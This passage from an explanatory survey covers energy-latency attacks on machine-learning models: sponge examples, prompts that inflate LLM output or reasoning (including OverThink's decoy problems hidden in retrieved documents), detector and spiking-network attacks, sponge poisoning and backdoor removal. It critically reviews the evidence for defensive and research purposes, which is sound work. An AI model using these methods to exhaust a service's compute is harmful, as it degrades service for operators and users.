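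Often the developer finds only some of the poison. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch without the known items then fails, because the remaining poison teaches the new model the same trigger. They instead use the known items to find and weaken the parameters behind the backdoor. Their method reduced accuracy by 1.41 percentage points on average, compared with 5.68 for the method it builds on.

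Retraining can take less computation if the developer starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. This works well for poisoned post-training data, since the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the shorter stages that follow. It helps less with poisoned pretraining data, which developers shuffle. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average after only 0.4% of the training, so almost every checkpoint comes after some poison. A model saved before the 40% mark would typically have been trained on fewer than 100 of the poisoned documents, too few to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Going back that far might be enough, but the developer would have to remove the remaining poison from the data and then repeat most of the training.

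## How does a sponge example make a network do more work?

A model trained on clean data can still be vulnerable to sponge examples, because two inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. Shumailov and colleagues (posted 2020, published 2021) call the difference between the average and the worst case the energy gap.

The gap between average and worst-case energy use comes partly from making systems efficient. Engineers save energy on typical inputs, for example by storing common words compactly or skipping multiplications by zero, and cloud companies can then base their price per query on the average cost. An attacker looks for inputs on which these savings disappear.

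Shumailov and colleagues identify two causes of the gap. Some inputs make a model read or write more tokens, and some produce fewer zero activations, so the hardware can skip fewer calculations.

### More tokens from the same number of characters

In the earlier example, one typing error raised the token count of "Athazagoraphobia" from 4 to 7. Shumailov and colleagues also tried a string of the same length with a slash after every letter. No common word or word fragment matched any part of it, so each of its 16 characters became a separate token.

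For each output token, a translation model consults every input token and every output token so far. If there are n_in input tokens and n_out output tokens, the number of these look-ups is about

n_in · n_out + n_out²/2

Four tokens in and 4 out require 24 look-ups, while 16 in and 16 out require 384, or 16 times as many for four times the tokens. Shumailov and colleagues give this quadratic growth as one reason sponge examples require so much computation. But each output token also requires much other computation that doesn't depend on the length of the text, so for short texts the total grows more nearly in proportion to the number of output tokens.

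An attacker can increase the number of output tokens more than the number of input tokens. A text of 16 characters can't contain many more than 16 tokens, but the output can grow until it reaches the operator's limit. Strange input probably delays the end-of-sequence token because the training data contained little like it, so the model can't reliably predict when the translation is complete. The attacker doesn't need to know the reason, since a search for inputs that require more computation will find ones with long outputs anyway.

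### Fewer zeros to skip

Many networks pass the values they compute through a function called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The results are called activations, and activation sparsity is the share of them that are zero. The next layer multiplies the activations by its weights. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and they can also compress the zeros so that less data moves to and from memory.

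Suppose a layer produces 1,000 activations and 400 of them are zero. The chip has to process the other 600. If an attacker finds an input that produces only 300 zeros, the chip has to process 700 activations, about 17% more.

Memory traffic accounts for much of the energy used. In their simulations, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that fetching one number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two numbers takes 3.7, so a fetch uses as much energy as about 530 multiplications.

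This part of the attack works only on hardware that skips individual zeros, because a chip that does every multiplication uses about the same energy however many of the values are zero.

### Energy as power multiplied by time

Both causes fit into the formula for the energy a chip uses:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) · t

Static power is what the chip draws when idle, and dynamic power is the extra it draws while its circuits switch on and off. The time t is how long the job takes. Dynamic power is

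P_dynamic = α · C · V² · f

where α is the share of the circuits that are active, C is their capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency.

Extra tokens mainly increase t, because the chip has to run the network more times. Having fewer zeros increases α, because circuits that would otherwise stay idle become active. It can also increase t.

The attacker can also affect the temperature and the clock frequency, but only indirectly. A hotter chip uses more static power, and when it gets too hot it slows its clock to cool down. The slower clock lowers the power but lengthens the job, and Shumailov and colleagues found that the total energy went up. Their attack several times heated a graphics processor (GPU) past the temperature at which it slows down, and sometimes crashed its driver software.

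### Two ways to search for expensive inputs

The search method that works for both text and images is a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding:

1. Start with a pool of random inputs.
2. Run the model on each one and record its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive 10%.
4. Combine pairs of these into new inputs, and make small random changes to them.
5. Repeat with the new pool.

For text, the algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of the other. For images, it takes some pixels from each parent. An attacker with the model's parameters can estimate the work in step 2 by counting operations, while an attacker without them has to measure the response time or the energy used.

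Shumailov and colleagues usually ran 1,000 rounds with a pool of 1,000 inputs, so one search could involve up to a million evaluations. The work the inputs caused stopped rising much after about 100 rounds, but that could still mean up to 100,000 queries, which is a lot for someone attacking a paid service. In *ThinkTrap* (2025), the same search did poorly on most of eight newer chat models when allowed only a small number of queries.

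Images also allow a search that uses gradients. The attacker needs the parameters and looks for the image x that minimises

−Σₗ ‖aₗ(x)‖₂

where aₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l and ‖·‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of squares. The minus sign means that minimising the expression makes the activations as large as possible. The number of non-zero activations would be a more direct target, but it changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. The formula is only a rough substitute. Raising one activation from 5 to 10 improves the score but gives the chip no extra work.

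This method doesn't work directly on text because a token can't change gradually.

### Results on language models

Shumailov and colleagues measured energy on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU, and estimated it for a simulated chip that skips zeros. They compared sponge examples with ordinary text from each task's test data and with random strings. The table shows some of the GPU results, relative to ordinary text, for attackers with full access to the model. Lengths are in characters.

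| Task | Length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| The same task | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French translation (WMT14) | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation (WMT16) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
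| English–German translation (WMT18) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian translation (WMT19) | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

On the grammar task, the model reads a short text and outputs one judgement, so the attacker can increase only the number of input tokens. Random strings do this almost as well as optimised ones. For English–German translation, random text uses about one and a half times the normal energy, and a sponge example uses about 28 times the normal energy.

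Nearly all of that increase comes from t. The WMT16 model used 8.57 joules in 0.09 seconds on ordinary text and 238.7 joules in 2.09 seconds on sponge examples. Energy rose by a factor of 27.84 and time by 24.18, so the average power rose by only about 15%. (The paper's table labels the times as milliseconds, but 8.57 joules in 0.09 milliseconds would be about 95,000 watts, and the card's limit is 250.)

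The size of the factor may depend more on the software's settings than on the model. In the simulations, the sponge examples for the last three translators in the table used between 47,900 and 49,600 millijoules. For each translator, the standard deviation was at most 0.06 millijoules, compared with 300 to 600 for ordinary sentences. Such uniform energy use suggests that every output had the same length, probably because each one reached the software's length limit. If so, the factor of 28 is roughly the limit divided by the length of an ordinary translation, and a higher limit would have produced a higher factor. The English–French sponge examples used much less energy and varied more, so the model probably ended those outputs before the limit.

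The factor also depends on how much energy ordinary text uses. In another experiment with the WMT16 model, the factor for GPU energy was 40.94 instead of 27.84, mainly because the ordinary text used 26% less energy. The sponge examples used only 9% more.

The abstract of the first version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper claimed increases of 10 to 200 times, and the final version changed this to about 30. For the shortest grammar inputs, sponge examples raised energy use on the simulated chip by a factor of about 20 in the first version and 1.16 in the final one. They used about 80 millijoules more than ordinary text in both versions, but the estimate for ordinary text rose from 4.3 millijoules to 505. This suggests that the later simulation includes a fixed amount of energy that the earlier one left out.

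### Attackers without the model's parameters

Attackers who could measure only time or energy did well against Shumailov and colleagues' own English–French translator. Either measurement could guide the search for inputs, and inputs chosen for a long running time on the GPU also used more energy on the simulated chip. Energy was the better guide because running times depend on what else the hardware is doing. In some experiments of this kind, results from two similarly configured servers differed by up to a factor of 10.

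To test the blind attack, Shumailov and colleagues created sponge examples for the WMT16 English–German model and sent them unchanged to three other translators. These are the increases over ordinary text:

| Target | Energy, simulated chip | Energy, GPU | Energy, ordinary processor (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French (WMT14) | 2.52 | 2.81 | 2.18 |
| English–German (WMT18) | 1.93 | 1.75 | 2.54 |
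| English–Russian (WMT19) | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.04 |
| The original model, for comparison | 35.62 | 40.94 | 33.61 |

Shumailov and colleagues take this as evidence that sponge examples transfer between models. But in their earlier test, random strings increased GPU energy by factors of 2.72, 1.36 and 2.76 on the same three translators. The baselines differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but the transferred examples seem to increase energy use only slightly more than random text does. The transferred effect may come mostly from the unusual spelling, which increases the number of input tokens in any model with a similar token list. The very long outputs seem specific to the model the attacker searched on.

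### The Azure translator

In the test on Microsoft Azure's translator, Shumailov and colleagues used only response times to guide the search. They ran four searches one after another, each for 50 rounds with a pool of 500 texts. The increase from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds was the largest they found, but all four searches produced inputs that took several seconds. The times Azure itself reported showed the same increase, so network delays didn't cause it.

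The abstract in one online copy of Shumailov and colleagues' paper gives the times as 111 milliseconds and 666 seconds instead of 1 millisecond and 6 seconds, because a conversion error printed each digit three times. The ratio is 6,000 either way, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The body of the same copy gives the baseline correctly as 1 millisecond.

The factor of 6,000 is far larger than any increase in the laboratory tests, and longer output probably explains only part of it. The 50-character inputs produced translations of thousands of characters, perhaps 40 to 200 times the normal length. The baseline of about 1 millisecond is also surprisingly low. Shumailov and colleagues' own translators took about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for an ordinary sentence, and 6 seconds is only 60 times as long as 0.1 seconds. Azure may have had much faster hardware, or stored the translations of some ordinary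 sentences and returned them without running the model.

Slow inputs often became fast when the researchers sent them again, and they suspected that Azure was caching its answers. The search had to keep finding new inputs, and the maximum response time rose and fell from round to round in a way they hadn't seen on their own machines. They expected that energy use had also increased by a factor of thousands, but they couldn't measure it.

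Shumailov and colleagues sent about 200,000 queries, including preliminary tests, so finding these inputs took much more effort than sending one. They limited the disruption by using only 50 of the 10,000 characters Azure accepted per request. They also worked at night in the data centre's time zone, told Microsoft about the problem and shared a draft of the paper. The test is from 2020 and doesn't show how the service would respond today. They proposed cutting off any input that takes more than a set amount of time or energy, which would have stopped these requests early.

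### Why the effect on image classifiers is small

An image classifier normally has no output loop, and software crops or scales every image to the same size before the network sees it. The attacker can't add tokens or anything like them, and can only increase the network's work by reducing activation sparsity.

Shumailov and colleagues tested seven image classifiers on the simulated chip. Their best sponge images used 1 to 3% more energy than ordinary photographs. The gradient search did better than the genetic algorithm on six of the seven classifiers. Random noise had worked fairly well as text, but noise images used less energy than photographs, about 4% less on ResNet-18.

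Even a perfect attack could only cancel the energy saved by skipping zeros. In the simulation, those savings were 13% for ordinary photographs on ResNet-18 and 29% on DenseNet-161, a deeper network, so an image that produced no zeros would increase energy use by 15% and 41%. The actual sponge images increased it by 3.1% and 2.2%. The chip still saved at least 10% in every case, so the paper's results don't support the claim in Shumailov and colleagues' conference slides that they "fully negated benefits from acceleration" for some vision tasks.

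Effects this small are hard to measure on real hardware. On a CPU, sponge images made a small classifier called MobileNet use 1.5% more energy, and it took 100 to 300 measurements of each type of image to confirm the difference. GPU readings had a standard deviation of over 15%, too high to detect an effect of a few per cent.

### Plain images work about as well

Müller and Quiring (2024) found, in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, that both of the original search methods had produced sponge images with large areas of nearly uniform colour. The photographs that gave the fewest zero activations were also mostly plain.

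The explanation involves three steps that many image classifiers repeat. A convolution applies the network's filters, which respond to patterns such as edges. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales the filter's output z, using numbers fixed during training:

z′ = γ · (z − μ)/s + β

where μ and s are the typical mean and spread of that filter's output, and γ and β are learned. Finally, ReLU sets z′ to zero if it is negative. For positive γ, the value survives if z is above the threshold

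θ = μ − βs/γ

A plain area contains no pattern, so the filters' outputs are all close to zero. Suppose they lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and the threshold is −0.1. Every value is above the threshold, so ReLU produces no zeros. If the outputs for a detailed photograph are spread evenly between −2 and 2, only about 52% are above the threshold. With a threshold of +0.1, the plain image would be a much worse sponge example, because all its values would become zero. Müller and Quiring found that the thresholds in common networks are more often negative than positive, so plain images produce fewer zeros overall.

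Müller and Quiring used this to make sponge images without optimisation, choosing pixel values at random from a very narrow range. On three of the seven networks, these images left fewer zeros after ReLU than either of the original methods. On the other four, the share of activations that weren't zero was within 0.03 of the better original method's. The original methods took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while generating one of these images takes almost no time. Müller and Quiring also picked the 100 photographs that needed the most computation from a collection of 50,000. These worked about as well as the original attacks on some networks, and a person would see nothing unusual about them.

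Müller and Quiring counted zeros but did not measure energy. On ResNet-18, plain images raised the share of non-zero activations after ReLU from 0.592 to 0.710. In Shumailov and colleagues' results for the same network, a rise from 0.596 to 0.685 increased simulated energy by only 3.1%, because many of the network's values don't come from ReLU. At that rate, plain images would probably increase it by about 4%.

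So the original vision attack seems to have mostly produced plain images, after considerable computation. An attacker can draw one without the parameters or any measurements, and images made for one network also worked on the others. Full access to an image classifier therefore helps the attacker little, whereas on the translators it raised the factor from about 2 or 3 to about 30. Plain images are also common in ordinary use, such as photographs of the sky or of sea life under water. A filter that rejected them would block harmless users, and a device that can't handle a few per cent more energy use would have trouble even without an attacker.

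One observation by Shumailov and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. On ResNet-18, photographs of wings and spotlights produced the most zeros and photographs of greenhouses and howler monkeys the fewest, although pictures of wings and spotlights often have plain backgrounds. Plainness may therefore be only one of several things that determine sparsity.

Müller and Quiring don't rule out a stronger attack on image classifiers, but they see two obstacles. The input has less influence on deeper layers, and it is hard to find one image that activates every filter because different filters respond to different patterns. Their explanation can also help developers save energy. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on 2,510 plain photographs increased its activation sparsity on other plain photographs by 4.5% on average. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen photographs had no such effect.

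## Which newer models can be made to run longer, and by how much?

Shumailov and colleagues' sponge examples worked far better on translation models than on image classifiers, which do almost the same work on every image. Later attacks mostly target models in which the input affects how often some compute-intensive step runs. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, call this "intermediate-work amplification". The step can be generating another token, comparing two boxes in an image, running another layer of a network or passing on a spike in a spiking neural network.

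### Longer answers

If a model had the same probability p of picking the end-of-sequence token at every step, its average answer would have 1/p tokens, which is 100 tokens at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. The attacker has to keep this probability very low throughout the answer. Even at 0.1% per step, the chance of getting past 10,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Dong and colleagues' Engorgio attack searches for a prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token as unlikely as possible. The search follows gradients through the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) cites a two- to 13-fold increase in output length for Engorgio and says the attack partly transfers to other models.

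Later tests found a smaller effect. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran Engorgio on three open reasoning models and three sets of mathematics questions, and the answers became 1.2 to 3.6 times as long. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent Engorgio prompts to ten models without using those models' parameters. The answers averaged 282 to 731 tokens, depending on prompt length, compared with 1,158 for ordinary factual questions. Both teams were presenting their own attacks and had little reason to make Engorgio perform as well as possible. Still, Liu and colleagues' result suggests that its prompts are of little use against a model the attacker can't inspect.

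AutoDoS needs only the ability to send prompts. It expands a request along a tree of variations and uses the model's responses to refine them. Feiglin and colleagues cite a more than 250-fold increase in response time. When Liu and colleagues tried it on their ten models, the answers averaged 11,585 tokens, about ten times as many as for factual questions. The prompts themselves averaged 5,215 tokens. On Claude 4.5, AutoDoS produced longer answers than Liu and colleagues' own attack.

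Altered images can also make models that describe them give longer answers. Feiglin and colleagues cite increases of about eight times for one such attack and up to 30 times for another, which makes the model repeat itself.

### Requests that simply ask for a lot of text

An attacker may not need an optimised prompt. Feiglin and colleagues tested nine kinds of plain request, such as asking for more than a thousand quiz questions, a poem that never ends or the full text of an old book. They sent 100 requests of each kind to nine models, four times each, and cut off every answer at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they also sent 100 ordinary messages from a public collection of conversations.

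The plain requests led to longer answers on all nine models. Answers hit the 5,000-token limit most often when the request asked for a huge number of words or items, or for text that splits into unusually many tokens. On most models, a request that produced a very long answer once usually did so again.

GPT-5 refused 10% of the requests that named a huge length, and Gemma-2-9B refused 78%. Several models still produced nearly 5,000 tokens of explanation or partial answers after declining the task.

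Anyone with an ordinary account can send such requests. They contain no hidden trick, and the model only does what the user asked, so whether a request counts as an attack depends on the sender's purpose.

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it writes more of them when the problem seems harder. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 791 tokens on short factual questions and 18,136 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. An attacker can therefore lengthen the output by giving the model more to reason through, without interfering with the end-of-sequence token.

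Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish two outcomes. In overthinking, the model stays on the task but does far more work than necessary before stopping. In unbounded drift, it loses track of the task or gets into a loop, and may run until it reaches a limit.

**Decoy problems.** Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack hides a demanding extra problem in a document the model will read, such as a web page that a chatbot retrieves. The model then works on both this problem and the user's question. The attacker must control the document but needs no access to the model or the user's account. Feiglin and colleagues cite slowdowns of 18 and 46 times on two sets of factual questions. Miao and colleagues tested four variants on mathematics questions, and the answers ranged from about half to seven times their normal length. These tests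 used different models and questions, so they don't refute the original result, but a factor of 46 is not typical.

**Trained puzzles.** Trying many prompts and keeping those with the longest responses gets slower as the prompts improve, because longer responses take more time to generate. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a response took 23 seconds for a weak prompt and 191 seconds for a strong one. For their attack, ReasoningBomb, they trained a small network to predict response length from an open model's internal values after that model has read the prompt. Each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The correlation between predicted and true length was 0.75 on the training data and 0.56 on a different model.

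They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write short puzzles that were predicted to make the target produce long outputs. They also had to reward variety, because otherwise the model wrote almost the same puzzle every time. Once trained, the model attacks its target only by sending it prompts.

With puzzles of up to 256 tokens, the ten target models produced 18,759 tokens on average. These are the averages for other prompts on the same models:

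| Prompt | Tokens produced | ReasoningBomb's increase over it |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16.2 |
| Everyday reasoning questions (SimpleBench) | 4,268 | 4.4 |
| AIME contest problems | 11,926 | 1.6 |
| Puzzles by a language model without the attack training | 13,904 | 1.3 |

Most of the effect comes from asking a hard puzzle, and the special training accounts for about a third. An attacker who lacks the skill or computing power to train a model could copy contest problems and still get almost two-thirds as many tokens as one who did the training.

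*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits how reasoning models often work for a long time on problems that have no answer. The attack splits mathematics problems into premises and a final question. A genetic algorithm then swaps these parts between problems, or adds and deletes premises, and keeps the versions whose responses score best on a combination of length and the number of words that signal hesitation. The attacker needs only to send prompts and read the responses, and the search took about 60 queries per model.

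On MATH, a set of competition problems, the genetic algorithm's modified problems increased DeepSeek-R1's average response from 355 to 8,817 tokens, a factor of 24.8. The factors for Qwen3-Thinking, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2. Problems from which other researchers had removed a premise by hand also produced much of this increase. Responses to the genetic algorithm's problems were only 1.4 to 2.0 times as long as responses to those.

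**Loops and self-doubt.** Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RECUR*, tried to get models into a loop. They scored each possible next token by

(probability of the token) / (entropy of the prediction after it)

A token scores high if the model is likely to pick it and would then be nearly certain what comes next. Text this predictable can start to repeat. The researchers began with questions containing a false claim about a simple mathematics problem, then steered the model's reasoning towards high-scoring tokens until it looped. They shortened the resulting text and used it as a prompt, because models tend to repeat their own reasoning when it appears in a prompt. Building the prompt requires access to token probabilities, but using it doesn't. Responses were up to 11 times as long as those to ordinary questions.

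Miao and colleagues' Chatter Attack adds a 20-token prefix that makes the model begin its response with a short phrase of doubt. They argue that a short target is easier to optimise than the end-of-sequence probability over thousands of steps, where one unexpected token can redirect the response. Two other terms in the objective make the model keep attending to the phrase and stay uncertain about its next token. The attacker uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens for the prefix, then tests them.

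On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this made the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model 31.5 times as long. On the same problems, it made responses 7.8 times as long for gpt-oss-20b and 3.3 times as long for QwQ-32b. A second version, which does not use gradients, made the 7-billion-parameter model's responses 18.5 times as long. Miao and colleagues call this version a black-box attack, but its objective uses token probabilities, which not every service gives its customers.

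### More candidate boxes in object detectors

An object detector, such as the one in a self-driving car, proposes many overlapping boxes that might contain objects. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest. If no boxes overlap enough to be deleted, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

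The attacker wants the detector to propose many boxes with enough confidence to reach this step but too little overlap for it to delete them. The Phantom Sponges attack uses a single pattern that, when added to any image, makes the detector propose such boxes while still detecting the real objects. The attacker usually computes the pattern from the detector's parameters.

The total running time grows by a smaller factor than the number of candidate boxes. Gu and colleagues describe Groundswell, an attack that increased the number of boxes on one detector from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of 188. In the worst case, the number of comparisons between boxes would rise from 5,050 to about 180 million. The total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7, because the network that proposes the boxes takes the same time as before and a GPU can make many comparisons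 at once. At this setting, the detector also found only 18% of the objects it had detected before. A less conspicuous setting kept 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds, a factor of 1.6.

Other researchers report larger effects. Gu and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in time per image for an attack called Overload and delays of up to 8.1 seconds for DetStorm, which was designed to work through a camera.

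Monteuuis and colleagues evaluated four earlier attacks of this kind on 15 detectors and seven hardware platforms. The attacks didn't transfer between versions or sizes of a detector, so the attacker has to know exactly which one the target uses. Two use a fixed pattern, which stopped working on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. These findings make an attack on an unknown car look difficult, though the study didn't test DetStorm.

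### More layers in early-exit networks

Some networks save computation by stopping early on easy inputs. They have classifiers partway through, and if one is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. The attacker changes the input to keep every early classifier below its confidence threshold, typically by following gradients computed from the network's parameters.

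The number of layers limits how much computation an attack on an early-exit network can add. Suppose a network has ten layers and an exit after the third, and 80% of ordinary inputs leave there. The average input then uses 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 layers. An attack can make an input use all ten, which is 2.3 times the average and 3.3 times what an easy input uses. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks can bring the computation close to that of an ordinary network without exits, and sometimes above it. The excess presumably comes from the extra classifiers at the exits, which also take some computation.

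### More spikes in spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, a neuron builds up a charge from incoming signals and sends out a spike when the charge reaches a threshold. On specialised chips, a neuron that doesn't spike uses almost no energy. Each spike causes one operation at every connection leading out of the neuron, so the energy for an input is approximately

E = e · Σ (spikes sent by a neuron × its outgoing connections)

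where the sum covers all neurons and e is the energy per operation, 23.6 picojoules on Intel's Loihi chip.

The attack in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* alters an input to push every neuron to spike at every time step, while trying to keep the changes small and the predicted class the same. When the attacker had the network's parameters and optimised each input separately, the number of operations rose by factors of 1.5 to 2.6 on three networks, and the prediction stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs. A real device would have to wait for this optimisation before processing each input, so the attack is better treated as a worst case than as a practical threat.

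The researchers also computed one fixed pattern to apply to every input, which takes about a minute and needs no further optimisation. The pattern multiplied the number of operations by only 1.09 to 1.24 and lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points. They estimated the energy from the formula rather than measuring it on a chip. On a device that recognises one gesture per second, the pattern would use about 7 extra watt-hours a year, less than a typical phone battery holds.

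### Why the headline factors cannot be ranked

Suppose a language model needs 0.2 seconds to start and 0.02 seconds per token. An ordinary answer of 100 tokens takes 2.2 seconds, and an attack that produces 10,000 tokens takes 200.2 seconds, or 91 times as long. If the operator limits answers to 2,000 tokens, the attack takes at most 40.2 seconds, and the factor falls to 18. If the limit stays at 10,000 but ordinary answers have 1,000 tokens, the factor is 9.9. As with the translators, the factor for an attack that reaches the limit depends mostly on that limit and the length of ordinary answers.

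Feiglin and colleagues' experiment limited answers to 5,000 tokens. GPT-5's answers to ordinary messages averaged 1,933 tokens, so no answer could be more than 2.6 times that average. Claude Sonnet's averaged 310 tokens, so its answers could reach 16 times the average. A larger increase for Claude would therefore not have meant that it was easier to attack.

Some reported factors don't compare an attack with ordinary use. The abstract of *ReasoningBomb* gives an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the prompt. In that setting, the puzzles averaged 60 tokens and the responses 17,096. A 12-token question with an ordinary answer of 1,200 tokens would have a ratio of 100. The longer puzzles produced longer responses, averaging 18,759 tokens, but their ratio was only 104 because the prompts were three times as long. The attack produced 6 to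 7 times as many tokens as the average for the two sets of ordinary questions.

The headline factor for the genetic algorithm, 26.1, is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest response under attack (12,206 tokens) to its longest normal response (467 tokens). Gemini's longest response under attack was longer, at 18,011 tokens, but its factor was 2.7 because its longest normal response was already 6,775 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's normal responses also look too short. They averaged 355 tokens on these competition problems, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 791 for the same model on short factual questions. Wang and colleagues may have chosen unusually easy problems or left part of the reasoning out of the count.

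Researchers also measure different things. In Groundswell, the number of boxes rose 188-fold and the time 2.7-fold. In Miao and colleagues' strongest result, the number of tokens rose 31.5-fold and the time 22-fold. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing an attack with ordinary inputs of similar length and type, on the same model, hardware and settings, and choosing those inputs before seeing the results. They also recommend reporting the attacker's effort, since sending a prompt is much easier than putting a pattern in front of a car's camera.

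The factors below are for tokens unless the table gives another measure.

| Mechanism | Access needed | Baseline | Increase | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers: Engorgio | Parameters | Ordinary output length | 2–13 | Feiglin and colleagues, citing the original paper |
| Longer answers: Engorgio, later test | Parameters | Same questions without the attack | 1.2–3.6 | Miao and colleagues |
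| Longer answers: AutoDoS | Prompts only | Ordinary response time | Over 250 (time) | Feiglin and colleagues, citing the original paper |
| Longer answers: AutoDoS, later test | Prompts only | Average for two sets of ordinary questions | 4.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Longer answers: plain requests | Prompts only | Ordinary messages | At most 2.6–16, depending on the model | Feiglin and colleagues |
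| Longer reasoning: OverThink | A document the model reads | Factual questions without the decoy | 18 and 46 (slowdown) | Feiglin and colleagues, citing the original paper |
| Longer reasoning: ReasoningBomb | Prompts only, after training with an open model | Average for two sets of ordinary questions | 6.3–6.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| Longer reasoning: genetic algorithm | Prompts only | Unaltered MATH problems, average length | 3.6–24.8 | Wang and colleagues |
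| Reasoning loops: RECUR | Token probabilities to build the prompt | Ordinary questions | Up to 11 | Wang and colleagues |
| Self-doubt: Chatter Attack | Parameters | Same questions without the prefix | 1.7–31.5 | Miao and colleagues |
| More candidate boxes: Groundswell | Usually the detector's parameters | Unaltered images | 1.6–2.7 (time) | Gu and colleagues |
| More layers: early-exit networks | Usually parameters | Average input in the ten-layer example | At most 2.3 (layers) | Calculated above |
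| More spikes: separate change for each input | Parameters | Same inputs, unaltered | 1.5–2.6 (operations) | *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* |
| More spikes: one fixed pattern | Parameters | Same inputs, unaltered | 1.09–1.24 (operations) | *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* |

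## Can poisoned training make a model expensive to run?

Sponge poisoning tampers with a model's training so that ordinary inputs take more energy to process. The attacker has to tamper only once, whereas an attacker who relies on sponge examples has to send an energy-intensive input every time. Cinà and colleagues released their paper on the attack in 2022 and published the journal version in 2025. They designed the attack for image classifiers on chips that skip zero activations, where the best sponge images had raised energy use by only a few per cent.

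### Rewarding non-zero activations

The dishonest trainer looks for parameters w that minimise

Σ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, w) over all training examples − λ · Σ E(xᵢ, w) over the attacker's examples

The first sum is the usual training loss, which keeps the model accurate. E estimates how many activations are non-zero when the network processes an image. Because E is subtracted, training favours parameters that make it large. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for extra energy use.

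An exact count gives no useful gradient, so Cinà and colleagues use a smooth approximation:

E = Σ a² / (a² + σ) over all activations a

where σ is a small positive number. Suppose a layer has four activations, 0, 0.01, 0.5 and 2, and σ is 0.0001. The four terms are 0, 0.5, 0.9996 and 0.99998, so E is about 2.5, while the exact count is 3. With σ at 0.000001, E would be 2.99. But a very small σ makes the formula almost as abrupt as the exact count, and the attack then works less well.

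Raising the first activation from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.99 to E, nearly a full count, while raising the last from 2 to 4 adds only 0.00002. Shumailov and colleagues instead measure the length of the activation vector, which the first change would barely affect and the second would nearly double.

When Cinà and colleagues trained networks with the length measure, energy use rose by at most 1% and in most cases fell. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one network's accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%. The length measure also conflicts with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps parameters small, while the approximate count doesn't, because it includes small activations too.

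### What the attacker has to control

In sponge poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure by adding the energy term to the gradient steps for some of the examples, but leaves the images and labels unchanged. Cinà and colleagues did this for 5% or 15% of the examples, and the share made little difference.

The attacker could be the company hired to do the training or, as Cinà and colleagues suggest, a participant in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in parameter updates. A malicious participant would control only its own updates, which a server would combine with many honest ones. The experiments make such an attack plausible, but they don't simulate federated training.

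Cinà and colleagues leave to future work an attack that only plants data, for example on the web. Müller and Quiring found that training data can affect sparsity, but the change they produced with plain photographs was small and saved energy.

### Energy, accuracy and repair

Cinà and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger VGG16, on three datasets. They estimated energy use with the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. Each energy figure below is a fraction of what the same network would use if the chip skipped no zeros, so 1 means that skipping saves nothing. The figures for poisoned networks are for the larger values of λ, with the attacker controlling 15% of the examples.

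| Dataset and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, repaired | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Energy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 90.3% | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
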